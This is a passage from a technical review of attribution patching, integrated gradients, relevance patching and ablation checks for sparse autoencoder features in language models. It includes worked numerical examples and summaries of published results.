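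The general proof works the same way. Some directions in activation space never vary across the observed prompts. Adding a linear function of the position along those directions to the output changes nothing in the data, but it changes the effect of any edit that moves the vector along them, as steering and ablation do. Each group in the study had at most eleven prompts, so its activations varied along at most ten directions out of thousands. In the median case, more than 99.9 percent of the length of a steering edit lay outside the directions in which the activations varied.

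The argument has limits. A larger collection of prompts would vary along more directions, and Guo and colleagues point out that observing ten directions doesn't imply that text in general varies in only ten. The proof also assumes almost nothing about the network except that its output changes smoothly. Someone with the model's weights knows far more, and the gradient gives the slope in every direction, including directions in which the prompts don't vary.

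For features chosen by the importance statistic, the attribution for one unit of steering was typically only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the probe's slope, so the probe overstated the local effect by a factor of roughly 20 to 35. Part of this gap arises because an edit changes the activations within one prompt, whereas a regression slope describes how the output differs between prompts, where everything correlated with the feature changes too.

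However, the gradient isn't always more accurate than the regression line. In one of their toy cases, an activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is a quarter of its square. Removing the activation lowers the output by 1 on half of the prompts and by 0 on the rest, an average of 0.5. The regression line predicts exactly 0.5, because zero occurs in the data. The gradient predicts an average drop of 1, because the slope at 2 is steeper than the average slope between 0 and 2.

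### How large an edit the estimate can handle

To find where the linear estimate fails, Guo and colleagues steered the models by adding and subtracting a multiple of a feature's decoder direction at the last token. They divided half the difference between the two outputs by the step size to get the real effect per unit of steering.

The smallest step was a quarter of the standard deviation, across similar prompts, of the vector's projection onto the feature's direction. This test used the 380 feature-task pairs with the largest probe slopes. The attribution had the right sign for all 380, and the median ratio of real effect to attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The steps changed the answer's probability by a median of only 0.02 to 0.09 percent, so the match mainly confirms that the gradients are correct and doesn't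 show that the effect of larger edits is linear.

The larger steps were multiples of each feature's highest activation on the evaluation prompts. At a step equal to that maximum, the attribution had the right sign for about 95 to 98 percent of the 756 pairs selected using the importance statistic. Its error was more than half the attribution's own size for 4 to 24 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, the error was that large for 65 to 74 percent.

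Removing a feature moves the vector by no more than the feature's highest activation at any one position, so an ordinary ablation falls in the range where the estimate mostly holds. But this steering test can miss errors that an ablation would reveal, because averaging a step up and a step down cancels any curvature that is the same in both directions. Suppose moving a feature by t changes the metric by 0.1t + 0.01t², and the feature's activation is 5. The steering test gives a slope of exactly 0.1 and no error. The attribution score is 0.5, but removing the feature lowers the metric by only 0.25.

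In the same experiment, the ranking degrades faster than the signs. For 28 model-task combinations with at least two candidate features, the researchers counted how often each method gave the top rank to the feature with the largest real steering effect per unit.

| Size of step | Attribution | Importance statistic | Probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| One maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
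| Two maximum activations | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Five maximum activations | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At one maximum activation, attribution nearly always had the right sign but found the strongest feature in only 16 of 28 cases. Random choice would find it in 3.3 cases on average. Attribution was still far better than the other two methods.

### Choosing sets of features on new prompts

The tests so far used the same prompts for attribution and ablation. Guo and colleagues also checked whether features chosen by attribution on some prompts have large effects on other prompts. They divided each task's evaluation prompts into five parts, chose up to ten features using four of the parts, and ablated those features together on the fifth.

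The comparison covered attribution and five rules based on activations and outputs: correlation with the answer's log-probability, a rank test, the difference in average activation between high-scoring and low-scoring prompts, the probe's slope, and the importance statistic. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the attribution set had a larger average effect than ablating the sets chosen by correlation, the rank test and the probe. Ablating the attribution sets changed the log-probability by 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations on average, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.03 for the probe's sets. Many of the probe's features seem to have fired rarely on the new prompts, which left little to remove.

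The other two rules did better, but attribution still beat the difference in average activation in 24 of 28 cases and the importance statistic in 23. The importance statistic won on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for its overall comparison with attribution included zero. The data therefore don't show that attribution is reliably better than this statistic at choosing sets. Guo and colleagues planned this comparison after seeing their main results. The comparison also counts a larger change in either direction as better, whereas someone who wants to correct a wrong answer needs a change in a specific direction.

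### Checking your own ranking

Published accuracy figures come from particular models, layers and tasks, so an important ranking should be checked against ablation directly. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) gives a good example, although it ranks attention heads, not sparse features. The study examined Qwen3-14B as it chose diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries. It used a gradient score to screen all 1,600 heads and selected about 40 or more at each decision for exact ablation. Saha Roy calls the screen "only moderately faithful" to the exact effects and judges every set of heads by intervention.

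Removing the eight top-ranked heads reduced the model's preference for the first letter of a code by 62 percent, while removing eight random heads as a control did not reduce it. Removing the eight lowest-ranked heads strengthened the preference by 36 percent, as expected for heads that oppose the choice. As a second control, Saha Roy ran the procedure at positions where the model was not choosing a code. It still flagged 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful, because a ranking always puts some heads at the top, whether or not they did anything specific.

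For sparse features on one prompt, the check could go as follows:

1. Use the same metric, baseline and positions as for the scores. If you summed a feature's scores over several positions, ablate it at all of them at once.
2. Run the model with the SAE spliced in and no edit, and treat any later effect no larger than the difference from the unmodified model as noise.
3. Choose about 50 features: the ten with the largest absolute scores, 30 at random from the other active features, and ten with strong activations but scores near zero.
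4. For each one, subtract (f − r)v from the original activation vector, which keeps the error term, and rerun the later layers without encoding the edited vector again.
5. Record the original metric minus the new one, so that a positive effect means that the feature helped, as with the scores.
6. Compare the signs of the top ten, the rank correlation over all 50, and a scatter plot of scores against effects.
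7. Ablate the top ten together, then ten random active features together, and compare the two effects.

The true top-ten overlap can't be computed from this sample because it requires the effect of every active feature. One substitute is to count how many of the top ten have a larger absolute effect than every sampled feature outside the top ten. If a feature from the random or low-scoring group has an effect as large as those at the top, the ranking placed it too low.

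The random group helps estimate how common such misses are, but it can't rule them out. If 10 percent of the remaining features were misses, a random sample of 30 would still contain none of them about 4 percent of the time. With 1,500 active features, a sample with no misses is therefore compatible with as many as 150 misses, though it makes a much larger number unlikely. The third group therefore targets strongly active features with small scores, where a locally flat slope could hide a large effect. If a single prompt matters enough, you can ablate every active feature, as Templeton and colleagues did.

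When a feature's score disagrees with its ablation effect, repeating the ablation with one hundredth of the edit can help identify the cause. The metric should change by about one hundredth of the score. If it doesn't, the code probably has a mistake, such as a reversed sign, a gradient from the wrong layer or a missing scaling factor. Rounding error can also hide very small changes, so the check may need higher numerical precision or a tenth of the edit. If the small edit does match, the gradient is correct and the full ablation is too large a change for a linear approximation to be accurate.

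The 50 single ablations, two group ablations and one unedited run take 53 forward passes, which can run in batches. Because these passes measure the real effects of the top ten features, a published list should show those effects beside the scores and order the ten features by effect.

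## Why the estimate fails and how to correct it

If a feature's attribution score agrees with a tiny ablation but not with a full one, the metric's slope must have changed between the actual activation and the baseline. Several methods correct for this curvature, but some take more compute per feature than ablating the feature would, and others change what the score measures.

### Curvature between the activation and the baseline

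Adding one more term to the Taylor expansion gives the main part of the error. Let d = f − r be the feature's distance from its baseline. Let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the entries of the activation vector x. Then

real effect ≈ d(g · v) − ½d²(vᵀHv)

The first term is the ordinary score. The number vᵀHv is the rate at which the slope g · v changes as the activation rises. The score grows in proportion to d and the missing term in proportion to d², so doubling d doubles the relative error. Other things being equal, features with very large activations get the least accurate scores.

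Suppose the metric is tanh(f), where f is the feature's activation, and f = 2. Since tanh(2) = 0.964 and tanh(0) = 0, removing the feature lowers the metric by 0.96. But the slope at 2 is only 0.071, so the score is 2 × 0.071 = 0.14. The second derivative there is −0.136, so the second-order term adds ½ × 4 × 0.136 = 0.27 and raises the estimate to 0.41. This is still less than half of the real effect, because the curvature also changes between 2 and 0.

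Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over n points along the way:

score = (f − r) × average slope over the n points

With ten points at 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1.8, the average slope is 0.528 and the score is 1.06. If the code sums the ten slopes without dividing by ten, the score is 10.6. This mistake is easy to miss because it multiplies every feature's score by the same factor and so leaves the ranking unchanged, but the scores are no longer comparable with ablation effects.

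| Method | Estimate | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.14 | 1 |
| One second-order correction | 0.41 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, points from 0 to 1.8 | 1.06 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, points from 0.2 to 2 | 0.87 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, points from 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.96 | 10 |
| Five second-order corrections in a row | 0.96 | 10 |
| Real effect | 0.96 | None (one extra forward pass) |

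With only ten points, their placement matters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses a formula that includes the actual activation and leaves out the baseline, which gives 0.87 here. Placing each point in the middle of its interval is nearly exact and takes no extra computation.

Ten passes per feature would take far more compute than ablating the feature. Researchers therefore usually move all the features of a layer from their baselines to their actual values together, so that the same ten passes serve every feature. The scores then add up to the effect of removing all the features at once, but each score can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing one. Suppose the metric is tanh(A + B) and both activations are 1. Removing either feature lowers the metric by 0.20. The plain score for each feature is too low, at 0.07, and integrated gradients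 along the shared path gives a score that is too high, at 0.48.

None of these derivatives helps if the metric is flat around the feature's actual activation and changes only further away. Suppose the metric is 3 − f when the activation f is below 3, and zero otherwise. At f = 5 its slope and curvature are both zero, yet removing the feature raises the metric by 3. Integrated gradients detects this effect because some of the points where it computes the gradient are below 3.

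### Where the curvature comes from

A sparse feature's contribution to the residual stream, fv, is linear in f, so all of the curvature comes from later layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives evidence that later layers are also the main source of curvature for ordinary neurons. Across three models, the curvature of the output metric, which includes the effect of every later layer, was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting scores with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

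Three operations in the later layers cause much of the estimate's error: the softmax in attention, the rescaling before each block, and the multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the feature.

An attention head computes its weights by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one and applying a softmax to the resulting scores. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, one of which holds a name, and a feature adds 9 to the name's score. With the feature, the name's score is 7 higher than the other position's, and its weight is 0.999. Without the feature, the name's score is 2 lower and its weight is 0.119, so removing the feature lowers the weight by 0.88. But the slope of the softmax at a difference of 7 is 0.0009, so the linear estimate is 9 × 0.0009 = 0.008, less than a hundredth of the real change. This problem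 is called attention saturation, and it can give a near-zero score to a feature that determined where a head attends, because the feature's strong effect moved the softmax into a range where it is almost flat.

Attention can also hide a feature from ablation itself. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions holding the same information. Lowering the score of one position shifts the weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. With s for the attention weights and G for the slope of the output with respect to each weight, they show that

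slope with respect to score j = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(Gⱼ − Gₖ)

If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, every difference in the sum is near zero, and so is the slope. This is called attention self-repair. The gradient and a single ablation then both give an effect of about zero, although removing all of these positions at once would change the output.

### Normalization

The model rescales the residual stream before the unembedding, just as it does before each block, so multiplying the final vector by 2 doesn't change the logits. If stretching the vector has no effect, the slope in the direction of the vector is zero, so just before the final normalization

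g · x = 0

for any metric computed from that position's logits. (Real models add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves a negligible remainder.) With a baseline of zero, the scores of all the features, the SAE's constant vector and the error term at this point therefore add up to zero on every prompt. It is meaningless to report a feature's share of that total. The identity doesn't hold earlier in the model, because later blocks add vectors whose size doesn't grow with x, so stretching x changes the proportions of the mixture.

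To see how this affects the individual scores, let x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the output be the first entry divided by the length, 3/5 = 0.6.

| Entry | Slope | Score | Real effect | Score with the length frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.096 | −0.384 | −0.4 | 0 |

Removing the first entry lowers the output from 0.6 to 0. Removing the second raises it from 0.6 to 1, because only the first entry is left in the vector. The table lists each effect as the output with the entry minus the output without it, so the effects are 0.6 and −0.4. The scores have the right signs but must sum to zero, so the first score is much too small.

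Freezing the length means treating the 5 as a constant in the backward pass. The first entry's score is then exactly right, but the second entry scores 0 because it affects the output only through the length.

Freezing also makes the estimate worse for small edits. If we remove only 1 percent of the second entry, the output rises by 0.00386. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.00384, while the frozen one predicts no change. Most sparse features make up a small part of the residual stream, so the ordinary gradient estimates their effect on the length well. Freezing mainly helps when a feature makes up a large part of the vector, or when we want to leave the rescaling out of the score.

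### Second-order corrections and the reliability score

The Hessian has about 17 million entries for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, but the correction needs only vᵀHv. After the usual backward pass, the code computes the number g · v, backpropagates from it to get the vector Hv, and takes the dot product of Hv with v. *When Attribution Patching Lies* uses this Hessian-vector product to correct attribution scores. For large edits, it also divides the path to the baseline into several steps and corrects each one separately.

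Each figure in the table is the average error on the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of the real effects. The tasks are completing sentences like the one about John and Mary and completing statements of fact. The figures in the integrated-gradients column come from ten separate passes for each head.

| Model and task | Plain score | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients |
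|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

Five corrections remove most of the error on the name task in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error, because the edit is so large that the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the path. On the factual task, no method helps much. Integrated gradients should approach the real effect as the number of points grows, so either ten points were too few or something besides curvature along the path caused much of the error.

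Across all components, not only the top five heads, a single correction cut the typical relative error by 72 to 90 percent for attention heads. For patches to the whole residual stream, the typical error fell to 14 percent, from 45 percent in Pythia-410M and 42 percent in GPT-2. Corrected attribution takes about three times as long as plain attribution. In Pythia-410M, a prompt took 2.2 seconds with the correction and 0.8 seconds without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, ten-step integrated gradients on each of the 1,024 heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

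Dividing the correction by the score gives a warning sign, the reliability score:

R = ½d²|vᵀHv| / |d(g · v)|

If R is far below 1, the missing term is small and the plain score is probably accurate. If R is around 1, curvature could change the sign of the score. In the tanh example, R is 1.9, clearly large enough to be a warning, although the true error is 5.8 times the plain score.

On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89 percent of the scores that were wrong by more than half. But this threshold flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those had errors that large. R distinguished good estimates from bad ones much better among components with larger effects.

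One of the flagged components was a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names. It had the seventh-largest real effect on the name task (0.77), but its plain score of 0.17 ranked it 27th. Its R of 1.32 clearly marked it for correction, which raised its estimate to 0.40 and its rank to 12th. On GPT-2, correcting only the components with R above 0.1 gave 97 percent of the benefit of correcting everything, with 28 percent of the compute.

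That saving is hard to reproduce for sparse features. The numerator of R is the correction itself, so anyone who has computed R for a feature can add the correction for free. An isolated R also takes a separate Hessian-vector product for each feature. A single product for all the features together is much cheaper, but it gives

½dᵢvᵢᵀH(Σⱼ dⱼvⱼ)

which mixes the feature's own curvature with its interactions with every other feature. An isolated correction needs at least one extra backward pass, which takes more compute than the single forward pass that measures the feature's real effect. For a handful of features, ablation is cheaper and exact.

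An appendix also reports a test on sparse features, using SAEs on two layers of GPT-2 small and 50 prompts from the name task. About 2,500 features per layer had a measurable effect. The correction cut the average error by 81 to 86 percent, but it could barely improve the ranking because the plain scores already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the real effects.

The main text leaves the nonlinearity of the SAE's encoder to future work. The encoder is not involved in computing the metric's gradient with respect to a feature, but it matters when estimating how one feature affects another, because the second feature may switch on or off.

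### Methods that change the backward pass

Other methods keep the path the same but change how gradients pass through the problematic operations. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes two repairs for attribution patching.

The repair for saturated attention recomputes the softmax exactly. It computes the new attention weights, subtracts the old ones and multiplies the difference by the gradient with respect to the weights, instead of multiplying the change in a query or key by the gradient. In the example with the name, it would use the true change of 0.88. Repairing the scores for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, the repair removed most of the false negatives among attention nodes, which are important nodes that plain scores rank too low. However, it works on the queries and keys of individual heads. A residual-stream feature can change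 the queries and keys of every later head, so applying the repair to thousands of features would take many more softmax calculations.

The other repair, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, so its real effect is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5 percent, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, which is twenty times too small. GradDrop runs one extra backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average to 0.09 in a model with 12 layers. Averaging absolute values loses the sign, so GradDrop can find overlooked features but can't show whether they helped or hurt the prediction.

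Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, go further and replace the gradient altogether. Their method, relevance patching, uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output backward through a network and divides it among the inputs of each operation. In practice it is a single backward pass in which the code

- treats the length in each normalization as a constant;
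- treats the attention weights as constants;
- replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input;
- halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the input multiply each other.

In the tanh example, the ratio of output to input is 0.964/2 = 0.482, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives exactly 0.964. This match depends on the baseline being zero. With a baseline of 1, the real effect is 0.20, but the estimate from the ratio is 0.48.

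Edin and colleagues show why the halving is needed. Let a query be 4X and a key 5X, so their product is 20X². At X = 3 the product is 180, and setting X to zero removes all of it. The gradient is 120, so the linear estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, because it counts the product's full value once through the query and once through the key. Halving corrects the estimate only for complete removal. Lowering X by 1 percent changes the product by 3.58, while the linear estimate is 3.60 and the halved estimate is 1.80.

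Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of name sentences in eight models, measuring how well its scores correlated with the effects of real patching. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were large for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream and smaller for attention outputs. These tests patched whole layer outputs, which is a much larger edit than patching a single sparse feature.

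For sparse features, relevance patching mainly saves compute. On grammar tasks in Pythia-70M, it chose sets of features that preserved about as much of the model's performance as those chosen by ten-step integrated gradients, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten. When Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with public SAEs, relevance patching did slightly better than integrated gradients for features of feed-forward outputs and no better for features of the residual stream. It helped much more with the neurons inside the feed-forward layers, where about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

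Treating attention weights as constant gives a score of exactly zero to any feature that acts only by directing attention, which is a serious drawback when explaining why the model attended to a particular word. Edin and colleagues therefore keep the gradient through attention in their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM). GIM freezes the normalization length, halves the gradient of products, and recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. A higher temperature makes the attention weights more equal. For example, if three positions have scores of 5, 5 and 0, and the first two hold the same information, the third position's weight is 0.003. Doubling the temperature raises it to 0.04. Shifting attention away from the first two positions then has a noticeable effect, and the gradient no longer vanishes.

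GIM aims to estimate the effect of removing several interacting parts at once. It does well at this, and Edin and colleagues report the best results to date on the circuit-finding part of MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues. For single ablations, however, *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that GIM has a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's name task, GIM raised the error on the five most important heads from 18 to 55 percent. GIM is therefore a poor choice for producing a ranking that will be checked with one-at-a-time ablations.

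### Learning the errors from a few ablations

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang measure some components exactly and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the others. This works because the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign.

For a single prompt, they allow 256 exact measurements per layer. They use some of these on a sample that covers both high-scoring and low-scoring components, take the median error in the sample, and add it to the score of every component they didn't measure. They use the rest on the components with the largest scores. On feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when they spent the same running time only on measuring the largest scores. The sample must include ordinary components, because the average error rose in eight of nine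 settings when they took the median error from the top-scoring components instead.

This correction improves the scores more than the ranking, because adding the same number to every unmeasured score leaves their order unchanged unless the ranking uses absolute values. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten components with the largest effects.

Their other version works over many prompts for the same task. If a component's score is too low on most prompts, the method can measure its average error on a few prompts and use that to correct its average score on the rest. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent on factual completion, but raised it by 52 percent on the name task in one of the models. Zhang and colleagues project that, where the calibration helps, it saves more computation than it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

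They leave sparse features to future work. Rare firing is likely to be an obstacle, because a feature active on one prompt in a hundred provides few errors to learn from.

### Attribution graphs

The methods so far estimate how a feature affects the output. To find how features affect each other, researchers can replace the nonlinear parts of the model with a substitute in which these effects add up. The main tool is a transcoder, which has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small with a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the feed-forward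 outputs of that layer and all later ones.

With transcoders in place, the remaining curved operations between two features are attention and normalization. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the normalization lengths at their values for the prompt. Every remaining path from an earlier feature to a later one consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so

input to feature t = Σₛ aₛ × wₛₜ

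where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the total weight of the paths from s to t. The sum also includes the token embeddings and the error terms. Each product aₛwₛₜ is an exact contribution within the substitute model. The products become the arrows of an attribution graph, which shows the steps from the prompt to the predicted token.

Contributions to a feature's activation can be larger than the activation itself. Ge and colleagues studied a GPT-2 feature that is active inside square brackets. At a token after a closed inner pair of brackets but still inside the outer pair, the features for opening brackets contributed 314 percent of the activation, and the features for closing brackets subtracted most of the excess.

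The estimate is exact only for direct effects. Each feature is still off below its threshold, so removing an early feature can switch off a later one, which makes the sum of the indirect paths wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of ablating the first in the real model.

The substitute also differs from the model. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, with 10 million features, produced the same most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes easy cases. To study a particular prompt, they add the transcoders' errors back as fixed terms, so that the substitute's output matches the model's exactly, but the substitute may still respond differently to changes.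 One layer after an edit, its response pointed in much the same direction as the model's (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. They suspect that frozen normalization makes the sizes of the responses especially unreliable.

The error terms are unexplained within the graph, and on unusual text they can dominate it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware written with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

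Freezing the attention patterns loses the most information. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature that fires on tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the graph treats those attention patterns as fixed.

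Ge and colleagues partly fill this gap with a second step, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. The split is exact because the score is a query multiplied by a key. They tried this on a sentence that contains "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", a GPT-2 head attends to the first "M" and copies it. The largest contributions to its attention score came from pairing a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the first "M". The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so the step is practical only for a few important heads.

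### When to correct and when to ablate

Plain scores are enough for shortlisting features from one layer if someone will ablate the shortlisted features anyway. The published comparisons with ablation and the GPT-2 test above both suggest that the scores are usually good for single sparse features. They may miss features that have very large activations, sit in early layers, or act by directing attention. A longer shortlist reduces this risk and takes little extra compute to ablate.

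If missing a feature would matter, two more rankings are worth making, each covering all the features at once. Ten-step integrated gradients along the shared path takes about as much compute as 30 forward passes. Relevance patching adds one more backward pass. A feature that ranks high on only one of the lists probably has a curved effect, and ablating it will show which list is right. The ablations should still include some strongly active features with low scores, because relevance patching misses features that only direct attention.

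Correcting scores instead of ablating makes sense mainly when there are too many ablations to run, for example when averaging the scores of thousands of features over hundreds of prompts. In that case, integrated gradients is the safest choice for sparse features, and relevance patching takes the least compute. The Pythia-410M and Qwen results show that correction does not always help, but checking a few dozen corrected scores against ablation shows whether it did on a given task.

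For a single prompt or a short list of features, ablation is better than any correction. It is also the only safe method for claims about how much a group of features contributes together, because their separate scores don't include interactions between them.

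## Redundant features, split features and the choice of dictionary

Curvature makes some scores wrong, and massive activations can fill the top of a list with features that another training run would not find. But a ranking can mislead even when every score equals the true effect of removing the feature, because removing features one at a time does not show what they do together, and a different dictionary would give different features to remove.

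### Two features that can replace each other

Suppose the metric is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two features and both equal 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the metric at 1, so each has zero individual effect. The gradients are also zero, because a + b = 2 is above the cap. The attribution scores therefore match the individual effects exactly, but they put both features at the bottom of the ranking, even though removing both lowers the metric from 1 to 0.

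The table compares this with two other metrics, again with a = b = 1. In all three cases, each feature's attribution score equals its ablation effect.

| Metric | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Sum | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the output is the product a × b of two features, it is zero unless both are active, so each feature gets credit for the whole output and the two scores add up to twice the joint effect.

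Integrated gradients along the shared path gives each feature 0.5 in the second and third rows. This moves the redundant pair off the bottom of the ranking, which is a good reason to run this method alongside the plain score.

### Causes that single ablations miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the theory of causation behind ablation. In this theory, associated with the philosopher David Lewis, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under this theory. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle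 if hers had missed.

A language model could contain the same structure. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which activate a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts, either detector alone might be enough to activate the third. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of components pushing the same way usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Partial redundancy is probably the more common problem. If a and b are both 0.6 in the capped example, removing either lowers the metric by 0.4, while removing both lowers it by 1.

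Another difficulty is that causal effects don't always carry through a chain. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a feature can strongly affect a second feature that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no net effect on the output, because it also triggers something that cancels the second feature's contribution.

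Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues had found a layer 3 feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit didn't explain how the model computed it. Mueller reran their method using this feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference. The new circuit contained layer 0 features for particular numbers, layer 1 features for sequences of numbers and layer 2 features for increasing sequences. The same method works for a top-ranked feature with one more backward pass, provided the feature is active, because the slope is zero below its threshold. The resulting list of features can be long and partly irrelevant. Mueller's circuit also included a feature for numbers inside citations, probably because many of the prompts contained citations.

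### Layers that compensate for an ablation

Later layers can also make up for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads copy the right name into the answer in sentences like the one about John and Mary. According to the review in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), when researchers ablate these heads, a backup head takes over part of the copying, and heads that normally lower the name's score lower it less. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of the model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect.

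*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) follows the process in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads one after another. As the surviving retrieval heads contributed less, the backup response grew, and the strength of the heads that suppress copying fell towards zero. When the study cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads hardly responded, so they seem to react to wider changes in the computation rather than to the missing direct signal.

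*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that some apparent repair comes from a link between the opposing heads and the main ones that already exists in the intact model, not from a reaction to the ablation. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head subtracts a third of whatever the main head adds. Removing the main head also removes the subtraction, so the metric falls by 2 instead of 3, as though the model had repaired a third of the damage. On the name task, all seven heads that fitted the study's model of this relationship opposed the main heads in this way.

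The backward pass runs through the later layers, so the attribution score includes the effect of a proportional counterweight and is 2, the same as the ablation effect. But a backup that switches on only after a large change has a slope near zero in the original run, so the score leaves out its compensation and is larger than the ablation effect.

One way to find backups is to score everything again after ablating the main components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for attention heads and looks for heads whose effect grows. To measure each head's actual repair, it froze that head while ablating the main heads. Growth and repair were positively related in 11 of 12 held-out tests, which covered four mechanisms and three prompt templates.

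The same idea works for sparse features and takes one extra forward and backward pass. If a and b are both 0.9 in the capped example, both slopes are zero at first. After removing a, the slope for b becomes 1 and its score rises to 0.9. But when both features score zero, the ranking can't be used to choose which one to remove first, and the shared-path scores are more useful.

### A large test of single-token features

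Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". These features are good test cases because there is little doubt about what they represent. At every position where a feature was active in a sample of web text, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and recorded the change in the model's logit for the feature's word. They compared these changes with those from subtracting other features of the same SAE with similar activations.

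Removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers, but the effects were often small. On Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Only 13 percent of features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58 percent of features for numbers.

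They also measured what they call recovery. Applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model gives a provisional ranking of the vocabulary. A feature counts as recovered if, after it is removed, its word's rank is no worse than about twice its earlier rank.

| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant effect | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
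| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
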